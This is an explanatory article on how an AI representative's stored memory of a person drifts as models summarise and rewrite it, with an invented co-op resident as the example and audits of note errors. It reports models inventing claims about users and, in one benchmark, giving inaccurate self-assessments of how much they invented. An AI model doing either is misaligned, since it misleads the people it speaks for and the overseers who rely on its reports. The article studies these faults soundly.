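# How an AI agent's memory of a person becomes distorted as it is summarised and rewritten

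## How an AI representative remembers a person

An AI representative is an AI agent that answers, decides or negotiates on behalf of a person and learns from its dealings with them. It might reply to a colleague about a meeting, tell a residents' committee what the person thinks of a proposal, or negotiate the price of a used car. To do this over months, it needs a memory of the person. In most current systems, that memory is ordinary text. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes notes about the person, an application stores them, and the model reads them in later conversations.

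The model also rewrites the notes as new conversations arrive. A rewrite can drop a condition that the person attached to a view, turn a passing doubt into a settled opinion, or add something the person never said. The next rewrite then starts from the altered text. Drift is the growing gap between the stored memory and what the person's own words support. Companies have so far built this kind of memory mainly for chat assistants, so those assistants are the best examples of how it works.

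### Why the memory sits outside the model

A language model carries nothing over from one request to the next. Kumari (2026) explains in *AI amnesia* that it generates an answer from the text that comes with the request. If an earlier conversation matters, the application has to supply it again.

Supplying a model with everything about a person each time it is used works only until the material exceeds the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can take in at once. This limit is measured in tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). Google's Gemini 3 has a window of one million tokens. According to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's account of how Gemini uses personal data, a user's emails and photos alone often exceed that "by orders of magnitude".

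Conversation alone can also fill a model's context window, though more slowly. A person and their representative who exchange 5,000 tokens a day, somewhat under 4,000 words, will fill a million-token window in 200 days. If the application reloads the whole history once a day, the model will have read about 100 million tokens by then, compared with 200,000 for a 1,000-token profile loaded daily. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, adds that the computation needed to relate tokens to one another grows with the square of the text's length.

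Long inputs also make models less reliable. Kumari describes experiments by a software blog, Developer Way, in which Claude Sonnet and GPT-5 became less consistent as the input grew. In one experiment, information in the middle of a long text was more likely to go missing. Newer models may do better, but the cost of long inputs remains, and it is the main reason developers have the model write something shorter.

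### Four kinds of stored text

Nadia, an invented example, owns a flat in a housing co-operative and has an AI representative that deals with the co-op for her. The representative's memory can hold the same remark in four forms.

| Kind of memory | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw record | The person's words and actions as logged, with date and setting | 12 March, chat about the co-op budget: "I could probably live with a higher service charge this year, if the money goes on the roof." |
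| Summary | A shorter text that a model writes to stand in for part of the raw record | Nadia discussed the co-op budget. She would accept a higher service charge to pay for the roof. |
| Reflection | A general conclusion that the model draws from several memories and stores as a new memory | Nadia cares more about the upkeep of the building than about low charges. |
| User profile | A standing description of the person, which the system edits over time | Housing: owns a co-op flat. Supports higher charges for maintenance. |

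Even in this tame example, "probably" and "this year" have disappeared by the second row.

Researchers often describe an agent's memory with terms from psychology. Episodic memory holds records of particular events, while semantic memory holds general knowledge without its original setting. Consolidation turns many episodes into fewer, more general entries. In Du's example, a user corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the system ends up with a single entry recording that the user prefers day, month, year. Du notes that consolidation usually depends on hand-written rules or periodic summarising by a model, and calls both fragile and hard to validate.

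Real systems combine different kinds of memory. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf, 2025) describes a system that keeps the latest exchanges word for word and has a model summarise the main topics every few exchanges. After every exchange, it also writes a concise long-term memory with a timestamp and topic tags. Its user profile starts as a set of empty categories, such as age, interests, personality traits and tone, which a model fills in and revises from the current conversation.

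### One update, step by step

In June, Nadia tells her representative: "I've gone off the roof idea a bit. Let's see the second quote first."

The application adds the conversation and its date to the raw record. A model then reads the conversation and extracts the claims that look worth keeping, which here might include "Nadia wants to see a second quote before deciding on the roof". Next the system searches its store for entries on the same matter, usually by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. It finds the note from March.

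If the model adds the new claim, the store holds two conflicting entries. If it merges them, the result may read "Nadia supports the roof repairs once a second quote is in". If it overwrites the old entry, the store records her as undecided and may lose her conditional acceptance of a higher charge. It could also delete the March note as out of date and write nothing in its place. None of these choices is absurd, but each leads the representative to give a different answer when the co-op's treasurer asks where Nadia stands.

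At the start of the next session, the application loads the whole resulting profile or only the entries that match the request. The model then treats the loaded text as facts about Nadia.

In the system of Westhäußer and colleagues, storing a new memory also updates the five memories most closely related to it. An offhand remark about the roof could therefore change entries on Nadia's finances or her neighbours.

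### Two update rules

The conversations, in order, are x(1), x(2) and so on, and m(t) is the memory after conversation t. There are two basic ways to produce m(t).

Recursive rewriting makes the new memory from the previous memory plus the new material:

m(t) = U(m(t−1), x(t))

Here U is the update step, usually a model with instructions to revise its notes. Rebuilding makes the memory afresh from the whole raw record:

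m(t) = S(x(1), ..., x(t))

where S is a single act of summarising.

Under the first rule, the memory after three conversations is m(3) = U(U(U(m(0), x(1)), x(2)), x(3)). Whatever Nadia said in the first conversation reaches m(3) only through two intermediate texts, m(1) and m(2). If m(1) lost her condition about the roof, no later step can recover it unless she repeats it. Under rebuilding, every conversation, however old, is one step from the current memory, because S works from Nadia's own words each time. S can still misread them.

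Recursive rewriting is popular because it takes little computation. Each update reads one set of notes and one conversation, so the amount of reading stays roughly constant over the years. Rebuilding requires more reading at every update, although a system can do it overnight rather than at every request. Once the raw record outgrows the context window, the summariser S also has to summarise batches of conversations and then combine the summaries. This produces two or three layers of summaries, whereas recursive rewriting may by then have produced hundreds.

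Surveys of the field mostly formalise memory recursively. Du's update rule computes the next memory from the current memory, the new input, the agent's action and the feedback on it, and Du warns that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream". In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) split the update into a formation step, which extracts candidate memories, and an evolution step, which consolidates entries, resolves conflicts and discards what seems of little use. They also allow a formation step that just appends each raw observation. If the evolution step then leaves the entries unchanged, the memory is the raw record.

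The rule often applies to each entry separately. Over a year, a note that no later conversation touches can stay unchanged, while a note on a subject Nadia raises every week may be rewritten fifty times. The notes on the views she talks about most are then the furthest from her original words.

### Where the designs came from

Most of these ideas date from 2023. Generative Agents, by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, simulated a small town of 25 characters. Each character kept a stream of timestamped observations, scored for importance, and a model periodically wrote reflections based on the stream. The characters were fictional, and the aim was to make them behave believably.

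*Recursively Summarizing Enables Long-Term Dialogue Memory in Large Language Models*, published by Qingyue Wang and colleagues in 2023, describes a model that updates its memory of a long dialogue from the old memory and the latest exchanges. This follows the first update rule almost exactly. Two other systems appeared that year. MemoryBank combines stored conversations with summaries and a portrait of the user. MemGPT treats the context window like a computer's main memory, backed by a searchable store of past messages and an archive. The model decides when to write to them and search them. Mem0, from 2025, makes the compare-and-choose step explicit. For each extracted fact, a model chooses whether to add it, update an existing entry, delete one or change nothing.

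### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at the end of 2026

Most of what outsiders know about memory in the large commercial assistants comes from the companies' own announcements and help pages. These sources describe what the products store and what users can edit, but give much less detail about how the products rewrite a memory from one version to the next.

ChatGPT's memory began as a list, and users mostly had to ask for something to be added. OpenAI announced the feature in February 2024, according to Gaertner's (2026) *A Durable Synthesis of You*, and said at the time in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". In April 2025 the company added what it calls dreaming, a background process that synthesises a "memory state" from many past chats, and in 2026 it made a stronger version the basis of the whole feature. In an example from OpenAI's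 *Dreaming*, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the improved system "continually updates a broader summary of relevant context". Users can read and correct a memory summary, but it is high-level and leaves out details. ChatGPT may list sources under an answer, such as a past chat or a file, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor behind the response.

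OpenAI does not say whether each round of dreaming starts from the previous memory state or from the chats. The Singapore example looks like an edit to an existing entry, but a system that rebuilt its memory from the chats in August would produce the same sentence. The company judges the system on whether ChatGPT carries useful facts forward, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. None of these criteria directly measures whether a memory preserves how tentatively someone spoke.

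Claude's method of remembering users changed in August 2026. Under the older design, which Enterprise customers can still have, Claude summarises conversations and combines them into one synthesis that it refreshes every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that deleted conversations drop out of the synthesis. This suggests that Claude rebuilds the synthesis, probably from summaries of individual chats, but Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly.

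The newer design keeps short files, one per topic, which Claude updates during the chat. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a project deadline that moves to September, which the next conversation already takes into account. Users can open, edit or delete each file. Anthropic does not say whether Claude rereads earlier chats when it changes a file. Since Claude writes in the middle of a conversation, it seems more likely to revise the existing file without rereading them, which would be recursive rewriting. When a user deletes a chat, the memories that came from it stay until the user deletes them separately, so someone could have a note about themselves and no record to check it against. If the chats still exist, Claude can search them on paid plans and cite the originals.

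Gemini draws on several sources. Users can type in facts such as "Remember that I don't own a car", an example from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. A separate setting lets Gemini learn from past conversations and remember "key details and preferences", according to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. In June 2026, 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* reported that the voice version had gained access to these memories. With the user's permission, Gemini also searches sources such as Gmail and Photos when the user asks a question, and adds what it finds to the context window. Venkatachary describes that retrieval in some detail and lists known errors, but gives no rule for how Gemini revises what it has learned from chats.

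One Gemini feature openly builds memories of a person from a summary written by another company's assistant. Google's *Make the switch* invites people to ask their current assistant for a summary of their preferences and paste it into Gemini, which analyses the text and saves the details. Gemini has the person's own words only if they also import their chat history.

### What a representative needs beyond this

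An assistant's memory of a person mostly affects its replies to that person. If ChatGPT recommends a restaurant in Singapore to someone who flew home last week, that person notices and can point out the mistake. A representative talks to other people on the person's behalf. When it tells the treasurer that Nadia supports a higher charge, the treasurer has little reason to doubt it, and Nadia may never hear about the conversation.

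To state her view properly, the representative needs a record of what she said, when, how firmly and on what condition. The record should also show whether a sentence is hers or a conclusion that a model drew about her, and whether she would want the treasurer to hear it. The representative must also be able to tell when she has expressed no view. Current products are not set up for all of this. For instance, Claude does not store a user's politics or religious beliefs by default. That is sensible for an assistant, but it is awkward when an agent has to speak for someone at a public meeting.

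A representative that decides in her absence needs still more from its memory, because a stored sentence then starts to work as a permission. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents whose behaviour depends on stored state, points out that a saved preference can silently set the defaults for an action, and that a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher. The survey proposes checking what entitles each stored item to influence an action, which people, tasks and times it covers, where it came from, and whether anyone can revise it or undo its effects. It also proposes asking whether each item is evidence, a preference or a commitment to act. Across the 435 works it coded, the survey found more effort going into accumulating and retrieving such state than into governing it.

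Nadia's remark in March is evidence of what she might accept, not an instruction to vote yes in June. Her representative cannot tell which it was from a profile entry that reads "Supports higher charges for maintenance".

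## What counts as a misreading, and how often a first note contains one

Nadia's council is asking residents about a proposed bus lane on the high street. In September she tells her representative, "I'd probably back the bus lane for a one-year trial, if shops can still get deliveries; I haven't read the traffic study."

The core of this remark is support for a bus lane. Almost everything else in it is a qualifier, a part of the statement that limits it. "Probably" makes the support tentative, "for a one-year trial" limits it to a temporary scheme, and the words about deliveries make it conditional. In the last clause, she says she formed this view without looking at the evidence on traffic.

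A misreading is a stored claim about a person that the raw record contradicts or does not support. A model can derive at least seven misreadings from Nadia's one sentence.

| Type | Faulty note | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost condition | Nadia would probably back a one-year trial of the bus lane. | Her support depends on deliveries. |
| Lost hedge | Nadia will back a one-year trial if shops can still get deliveries. | She said "probably". |
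| Plan turned into fact | Nadia has backed a one-year trial, provided shops can still get deliveries. | She described what she might do and has not yet answered the council. |
| Raised intensity | Nadia is very keen on a one-year trial, provided shops can still get deliveries. | Nothing in her words suggests enthusiasm. |
| Invented reason | Nadia wants a one-year trial because she hasn't read the traffic study. | She mentioned both things without connecting them. |
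| Wrong subject | Nadia needs deliveries to reach her shop. | The shops belong to other people. |
| Outdated view | Nadia would probably back a one-year trial if shops can still get deliveries. | The note was accurate in September, but in November she told the representative that she had read the study and opposed the lane. |

Dropping a person's hedge is easy to confuse with overstating the intensity of their preference. A hedge expresses how sure someone is, while intensity is how much they care, and a person can be certain of a mild preference.

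Several of these errors tend to occur together. A profile might well contain the short entry "Nadia supports the bus lane", which leaves out her hedge, the time limit and the condition. If the council then proposes a permanent lane with no daytime deliveries, a representative working from that entry would endorse a scheme she never accepted.

Leaving something out does not always produce a misreading. A note that omits the traffic study can still be true. Omitting the deliveries is worse, because it turns Nadia's conditional support into unconditional support. Sometimes a system stores nothing. *MemTrace* (2026), which includes an error analysis of the memory system Mem0, describes cases where a user stated a lasting preference or constraint and the model extracted no facts from the message. This leaves a gap in the memory, which a representative may fill with a guess.

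Notes can also become too general. *MemFail* (2026), a set of stress tests for memory systems, counts changing a preference for "sushi" into one for "Asian food" as a summary error. The equivalent note here would be "Nadia supports better public transport", which might lead her representative to back a tram line she has never heard of.

### Support, endorsement and prediction

A note about Nadia can be checked for errors against three standards. The most obvious is support, which is whether the raw record of her words and actions backs up the note. The second is endorsement, which is whether Nadia agrees with the note after reading it and thinking about it. The third is prediction, which is whether the note helps the representative predict what she will say or do. These standards usually agree. For example, "Nadia has always hated buses" would fail all three.

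Endorsement is appealing because the note is about her, and because people know things that their records may lack. *SEAM* (2026) describes a shared memory system for a community in one place, whose members could reply to the connections it drew between their posts. Twenty-one participants wrote 155 follow-up messages, and around a quarter corrected the memory or added to the original post. For example, the system had recorded a pet rat as a cat, and had not recognised that two accounts belonged to one person.

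Approval doesn't show that a note is accurate, though. Participants in the same study left 27 ratings, 23 of them positive, and mostly said they liked a response because it surfaced relevant memories or clear connections. Only two cited a correct answer. The sample is small and self-selected, but the problem is familiar. Nadia might happily endorse a note calling her fair-minded and community-spirited, whether or not the record supports it.

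The standards lead to different verdicts most clearly in awkward cases, such as a real change of mind. If Nadia turns against the bus lane in November, the September note becomes a misreading only if it stays in her profile as her present view. With a date attached, it is still a true account of what she thought in September, and she would presumably accept it as such. But if she tells nobody she has changed her mind, the old note still matches everything in the record, even though she would reject it as her present view and it would predict her vote wrongly. More careful note-taking could not have prevented this, because the representative would have to ask her again to learn of the change.

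Contradictory remarks are harder to handle. On Monday Nadia writes to a friend that buses should have the whole road, and on Thursday she writes to the greengrocer that a bus lane would ruin the high street. The record supports noting each remark with its date and audience, but not concluding that "Nadia is undecided", because she sounded sure both times. If the representative asks her, she may pick one view or explain that she was being polite to the greengrocer, and her explanation then becomes new evidence. The most predictive note might be that Nadia agrees with whoever she is talking to, but she is unlikely to endorse that and certainly wouldn't want the council to hear it.

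People also ask questions for relatives. Nadia asks which bus passes a person with a bad hip can get. She is asking for her father but doesn't mention him. The record supports only a note that she asked the question. Both "Nadia has a bad hip" and "Nadia's father has a bad hip" go beyond the record, even though the second is true. Nadia could easily clear this up. Her later questions are a poor test of a note's accuracy, because the false note about her own hip correctly predicts that she will ask more about hips and bus passes.

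People are most likely to disagree about the correct guess. Suppose a model infers from the September remark that Nadia would oppose a permanent bus lane with no trial, and she would. The guess predicts her well and she would endorse it on sight, but she never said it. A representative that needed an explicit statement about everything would pester her constantly, and anticipating people's wishes is much of what makes an assistant useful. But a right guess and a wrong one look identical in a profile, and once either sits among her actual statements, the representative may report it to the council as something she said. Labelling the guess "Inferred from her remark of September, not confirmed" solves much of this problem. The record supports that note, and the representative can see from it that it should check with her before relying on the guess.

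Support is the most practical basis for defining a misreading. Someone other than Nadia can apply it on the day the model writes the note, whereas endorsement takes up her time and prediction means waiting for her to act. But a literal reading of a log misses sarcasm and politeness. Auditors also have to allow some inference, since hardly anyone would object to the note "has a pet" about a person whose cat knocked over their coffee. How much inference auditors allow has a large effect on the error rates they report.

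### An audit of 400 notes

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, draw the line strictly. Their audit method, DerivAudit, breaks a note down into everything that must hold for the whole note to be true, including the factual claims, the relations between them and the qualifications. They call these requirements semantic obligations. If O(m) is the set of obligations in a memory m, and E is the available evidence from the record, then:

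Y(m, E) = 1 if E supports every obligation in O(m), and 0 otherwise.

Their example is "The user moved to Boston because of the new job". The record has to establish that the user moved to Boston, that they had a new job, and that the job was the reason for the move.

The rule catches the invented reason in Nadia's case. She did mention a one-year trial and say that she hadn't read the traffic study, so an auditor who checked only those two facts might accept the note. But DerivAudit requires separate support for the word "because", and the record contains none.

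However, the rule tests only what a note asserts, not what it leaves out. "Nadia mentioned the bus lane" passes, but it is useless without what she said about it. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for errors in memory systems, covers some of this gap. It compares stored memories with a reference set and, when judging updates, separates factual errors, complete omissions and partial omissions.

Liu and Zhao applied their rule to 400 unedited notes that models had written from conversations in two public benchmarks, HaluMem and LoCoMo, 200 from each. Two model instances judged each note independently, and a third resolved their disagreements without knowing which instance had given which answer. Human reviewers agreed with 96.0% of the labels in a sample.

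The judges first saw only the passages that the writing model had cited as its sources. On that evidence, 42.5% of the LoCoMo notes and 51.0% of the HaluMem notes lacked sufficient support. The researchers then used a keyword search to add up to 12 other passages from the conversation before the note. They did not count earlier memories as evidence, because those could also be wrong. With the extra passages, 60.0% of the failing LoCoMo notes and 59.8% of the failing HaluMem notes had sufficient support, which the writing model had not fully cited.

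That left 17% of the LoCoMo notes and about 21% of the HaluMem notes unsupported. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because a keyword search can miss a passage that supports a note. Liu and Zhao excluded the cases where the search had reached its limit. Of the 391 notes with a settled label, 78, or about one in five, were unsupported or contradicted.

The researchers analysed 160 notes obligation by obligation and found that the record contradicted only 4 of the 631 obligations. Most misreadings therefore add something that the record neither supports nor contradicts. They are harder to catch because a person who searches the record for evidence against the note will not find any.

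One HaluMem note presents a plan as a fact and connects two separate facts. A character called Sharon Brown hopes to establish a sports academy, but the note describes her as "actively building" it. Elsewhere, the conversation describes her social network as generally supportive, and the note turns this into support for the academy.

The paper gives four more unedited cases, and they match the bus-lane types closely:

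- A man who was learning about body modifications for his car has, in the note, already carried them out.
- Tim was learning the violin and had been playing the piano again for four months. The note has him learning the violin for four months.
- Sam was frustrated with his new phone. In the note he is frustrated with his progress at drawing.
- Calvin had agreed to continue a collaboration with the singer Frank Ocean, which the note describes as new.

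Tim's note passed when the judges saw only the cited passages, but failed once they saw more of the conversation. More context mostly helps notes pass, but it can also reveal an error that the cited passages didn't show.

These findings come from benchmark conversations, and people may speak less clearly to their own assistant than the characters in a test set do. The audit also examined each note only as the model first wrote it. In a separate test, Liu and Zhao found that errors of timing and certainty became far more common as models kept rewriting their notes.

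### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence from real people in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who obtained their chat histories under European data protection law and donated them for research. Sixty-five of them had saved memories, 2,050 in all. These memories come from ChatGPT's saved list, so the results may not apply to the background synthesis that OpenAI has since made the main part of ChatGPT's memory.

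Only 84 of the entries, or 4%, followed a message in which the user visibly asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something, so users had little direct say in what ChatGPT saved. Just over half the entries contained something psychological, most often a desire but sometimes a belief or intention.

The researchers had another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, rate how well each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. The last two groups make up 9% of entries, or about three for each person who had at least one. When two of the researchers checked 50 ratings, they agreed with the model about 94% of the time.

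In a typical weak entry, ChatGPT saved the request "Give me bands like Nirvana" as "User likes Nirvana". This is a guess, though most people would call it reasonable. The person might have been making a playlist for someone else. In another case, a participant asked for cheap meal suggestions that would give them more energy, and ChatGPT recorded that they wanted to improve their energy levels by adjusting their diet. The rating model counted this as a logical inference.

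The 9% could be too high or too low. GPT-4o did not see files that users had uploaded, so it marked some well-founded entries as unsupported, such as a name that probably came from an attached CV. But the history it used included memories that ChatGPT had saved earlier, and a wrong one could make a later entry look justified, which is the circularity that Liu and Zhao ruled out. The rating scale was also fairly lenient. A rater could easily accept "Nadia would back a one-year trial if shops can still get deliveries" as a paraphrase of what she said, even though it leaves out "probably".

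The study's abstract also reports, more reassuringly, that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users said. This figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history, so it cannot detect a lost qualifier. Every word of "back the bus lane for a one-year trial" is Nadia's own, but the phrase leaves out both her hedge and her condition.

### Twelve models and three facts

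Models go much further beyond the evidence when a task gives them a reason to. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, built a benchmark called MirageBench around 150 invented people. For each persona, a model received exactly three facts. One persona works as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, went rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat that knocked over the morning coffee. The model then had to complete six tasks for the user:

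- write a dating profile
- plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city
- write a letter of recommendation
- choose a $100 birthday present
- describe the user's home
- say what stresses the user most

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted each claim about the user from the responses and put it in one of four categories. A grounded claim restates the evidence, and a reasonable claim extends it by a single common-sense step. A stereotype relies on the person's group or occupation, for instance that a software engineer's apartment has a modern, functional design. A fabricated claim has no basis in the facts at all, such as that the climber wants to meet someone who shares a passion for adventure. The over-inference rate is the share of claims in the last two categories:

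over-inference rate = (stereotype + fabricated) / all claims

Across 12 models and 143,616 claims, the rate ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. About a quarter of the claims were grounded. Fabrication was roughly three times as common as stereotyping. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's answers, and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

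The tasks encouraged models to invent details, which helps explain these high numbers. Nobody can describe a stranger's home from three facts about work, climbing and a cat, and 57.8% of the claims in that task went beyond the evidence. The figure was 27.0% for the birthday present, where a model could work from a stated hobby. When the researchers asked the models directly to list what they could infer about the person, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the answers incorrect, which suggests that models can largely keep to the evidence when asked to.

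MirageBench's scoring is also strict. Any claim beyond the three facts counts as over-inference, even if it is true of the persona or implied by the task. For example, if a user asks for a weekend itinerary, the claim that they are planning a weekend trip counts as over-inference. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the rate an upper bound for tasks of that kind.

The 35–49% and Liu and Zhao's one in five measure different things, because MirageBench counts claims in finished pieces of writing and DerivAudit judges stored notes based on long conversations. But an AI representative both writes for a person and keeps notes about them. If Nadia asks hers to write a persuasive letter to the council about the bus lane, the letter is likely to contain reasons she never gave. If the memory system then draws on that letter, those reasons can enter her profile. MirageBench tested something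 close to this only in a small eight-round pilot, where most models steadily accumulated inferred traits.

Sun and colleagues also had each model check its own work. After each task, the model listed the claims it had made and sorted them into the four categories. Qwen3-8B classed 13.0% of its own claims as over-inference, the lowest figure of any model, while the independent judge put it at 48.7%, the highest. Kimi K2.5 classed 58.2% of its claims this way, against the judge's 43.1%. Across all 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to commit more of it by the judge's count, with a rank correlation of −0.60. With so few models, the estimate is uncertain (95% interval −0.90 to +0.06), and there may be no real relationship. Even so, the result gives developers no reason to choose a model because it reports few errors.

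Self-audits were more useful for comparing responses from the same model. Responses in which a model flagged many of its own claims tended to be the ones the judge found worst. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, the models scored between 0.58 and 0.83. A developer could use the number of claims a model flags in each of its notes to decide which notes to check first.

### Cases from users and from Google

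Benchmarks with a few fixed facts reveal little about notes that are about the wrong person or out of date, and the evidence on these is mostly anecdotal. Venkatachary lists known faults in Gemini's use of personal data, with examples but no rates. Gemini may conclude from a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets that the user likes the music, when the tickets were a present for a brother. It may treat a confirmation email as proof that someone kept a purchase they returned the next day. It can also miss a divorce and suggest an anniversary dinner. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* adds the example of a parent who doesn't like golf but appears in hundreds of photos from a golf course because they go there for their son.

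Corrections do not always help. In one of Venkatachary's examples, a user tells Gemini that they don't usually eat steak, and a week later it recommends a steakhouse.

*Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, includes several people's accounts of a different problem, in which chatbots bring up remembered details where they aren't wanted. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, told a chatbot about his separation so that it would leave his wife out of a travel plan. It then linked his crowded schedule and a bad day at work to the divorce. It also brought up his diet when he wanted restaurants for a holiday, though he didn't plan to diet there. Mike Taylor, who had once mentioned being a British expat, was recommended a place for a "proper pint" when he wanted American dive bars.

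These memories were all true, but the chatbot applied them too widely. An auditor who compared the notes with the raw record would have passed them all. Participants in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study with users of AI companions, described similar problems. One had a cold that the companion's memory still treated as current weeks later. Another would have preferred the companion not to remember a passing mood at all, or to keep it for a week at most. The study also concludes that specific experiences should not become fixed personality labels. In the newspaper article, Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, worries that a chatbot which keeps describing someone as anxious may make that account of themselves feel more real, and can "box you in".

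Errors can also enter when a model reads its memory to answer a question. In *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya had three people label the results of 500 memory questions put to a system built on one mid-sized model. Some answers were made up even though the correct information was in the text the model had loaded. Nadia's representative could have her September remark stored word for word and still tell the council that she supports a bus lane on a different street.

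## Why errors compound when a summary is rewritten from a summary

Liu and Zhao audited notes that a model had just written and found that about one in five lacked support in the record. A system that uses recursive rewriting then revises such notes, perhaps dozens of times. Errors compound if each revision tends to take a note further from what the person said.

The argument that errors compound has five premises, ranging from a mathematical theorem to a guess about how people talk to their assistants. The rates it uses are illustrative unless they come from a named study. Researchers do not seem to have measured these rates for a real person's views over many rewrites.

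### A rewrite cannot restore what the last note lost

Suppose the first note about the bus lane reads "Nadia would back a one-year trial" and her next conversation is about a broken boiler. The model that rewrites the note could guess that she cares about deliveries, but neither the note nor the boiler conversation shows that she said so.

The general result behind this is the data-processing inequality. In words, a text made only from another text cannot carry more information about the original source than that other text did. Let Q be what Nadia said about deliveries. The mutual information I(Q; m) is the amount by which reading a memory m reduces uncertainty about Q. If no later conversation touches on Q, then:

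I(Q; m(t)) ≤ I(Q; m(t−1)) ≤ ... ≤ I(Q; m(1))

*ConCise* (2026) proposes a way to shorten the notes a model keeps while it searches for an answer. It derives the same chain for summaries that a model rewrites after each search.

Suppose half the residents who would accept a trial insist on deliveries and half don't. A note that records Nadia's condition carries one bit of information, because it shows which half she is in. If a model would write "Nadia would back a one-year trial" whichever half she was in, that note carries no information about deliveries, and neither does any later note made from it alone.

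An agent that has only the summary must allow for every history that could have produced it, as *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. "Nadia supports the bus lane" could summarise her September remark or twenty years of campaigning for buses.

The model also has to choose what to keep before anyone has asked the later questions. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) lists details that look minor at that stage but often turn out to be needed, including exact values, negations and rejected options. Nadia's condition, for example, may look minor until the council publishes its delivery hours.

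The inequality shows that later rewrites can't recover lost information, but it doesn't show that any will be lost, because a rewrite can copy a sentence word for word. It holds only while new conversations don't return to the subject, an assumption *ConCise* states. If Nadia mentions deliveries again, the information comes back. The inequality also doesn't limit how much a rewrite can invent. A later note can make more claims about Nadia than an earlier one while containing less information about what she said.

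### Small losses add up

If each rewrite drops a given qualifier with probability p, independently of the other rewrites, the qualifier survives n rewrites with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.05, this probability is 0.60 after 10 rewrites, 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50. Nadia's remark has a hedge, a time limit and a condition. If these disappear independently, the chance that all three survive 10 rewrites is 0.21.

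A 5% loss per round may be too low an estimate for some systems. Liu and Zhao followed notes through repeated extraction and consolidation, and checked whether each still correctly described an event as planned, uncertain or done. With Google's open model Gemma, the share of notes with the wrong status rose from 15.8% at extraction to 78.1% by the fourth round. With Alibaba's Qwen, it rose from 12.0% to 92.6%. A 5% loss in each of four rounds would affect less than 19% of notes. But the mix of notes and the writing model's settings also varied between rounds, so Liu and Zhao don't attribute the whole rise to rewriting.

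Rewrites are not independent. The same model usually does all of them under similar instructions, so a phrase that has survived ten rewrites is probably one that the model tends to keep. Suppose half of all qualifiers have a 10% chance of being lost in each rewrite, and the other half are never lost. The average loss in the first rewrite is still 5%, but half the qualifiers survive any number of rewrites. If every qualifier had a 5% chance of being lost each time, almost all of them would eventually disappear.

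| Rewrites | Share surviving if every qualifier has a 5% risk | Share surviving if half have a 10% risk and half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) reports results closer to the second pattern, heavy early losses and then a plateau. In its simulated software projects, a model's accuracy on the original facts fell from 90.1% to 43.2% after one round of summarising and to 36.8% after three.

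So the simple formula probably overstates how much is lost in the long run. Whether this helps Nadia depends on which details survive. According to *ConCise*, numbers, times and lists degrade most easily. Du argues that each pass drops rare details first, even critical ones, and gives the hypothetical example of a single early instruction never to call a company's live database directly. In the experiment by Dennis and colleagues, preferences about how the model should work, which tend to recur, survived best. By this reasoning, Nadia's support for the bus lane is more likely to survive than her qualifiers. If the losses levelled off with only her support remaining, the summary would still mislead the council.

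Losses don't accelerate under either version of the formula. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, predict that they will, so that errors more than double when the number of summaries doubles. They tested this on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, which read a long document containing twelve facts. When the model kept overwriting its memory with a new summary, it recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts, and did worst when it summarised most often. When it could search an archive of the original text, it recalled about 95%. The gap is large, but it doesn't show that losses accelerate, which would require one error to make the next more likely.

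### Corrections limit the damage, if they arrive

So far a wrong entry stays wrong forever, which is too pessimistic because Nadia can correct her representative. Let r be the probability that a wrong entry is put right between one rewrite and the next, and let w(t) be the share of entries that are wrong after t rewrites:

w(t) = (1 − r) · w(t−1) + p · (1 − w(t−1))

In the long run, the share of wrong entries approaches p/(p + r). With p = 0.05 and r = 0.02, 71% of entries end up wrong, but with r = 0.2 only 20% do. This takes time. If every entry starts out correct and r = 0.02, the share is 37% after 10 rewrites and 70% after 50, so a short trial would make a memory system look much better than it will eventually be.

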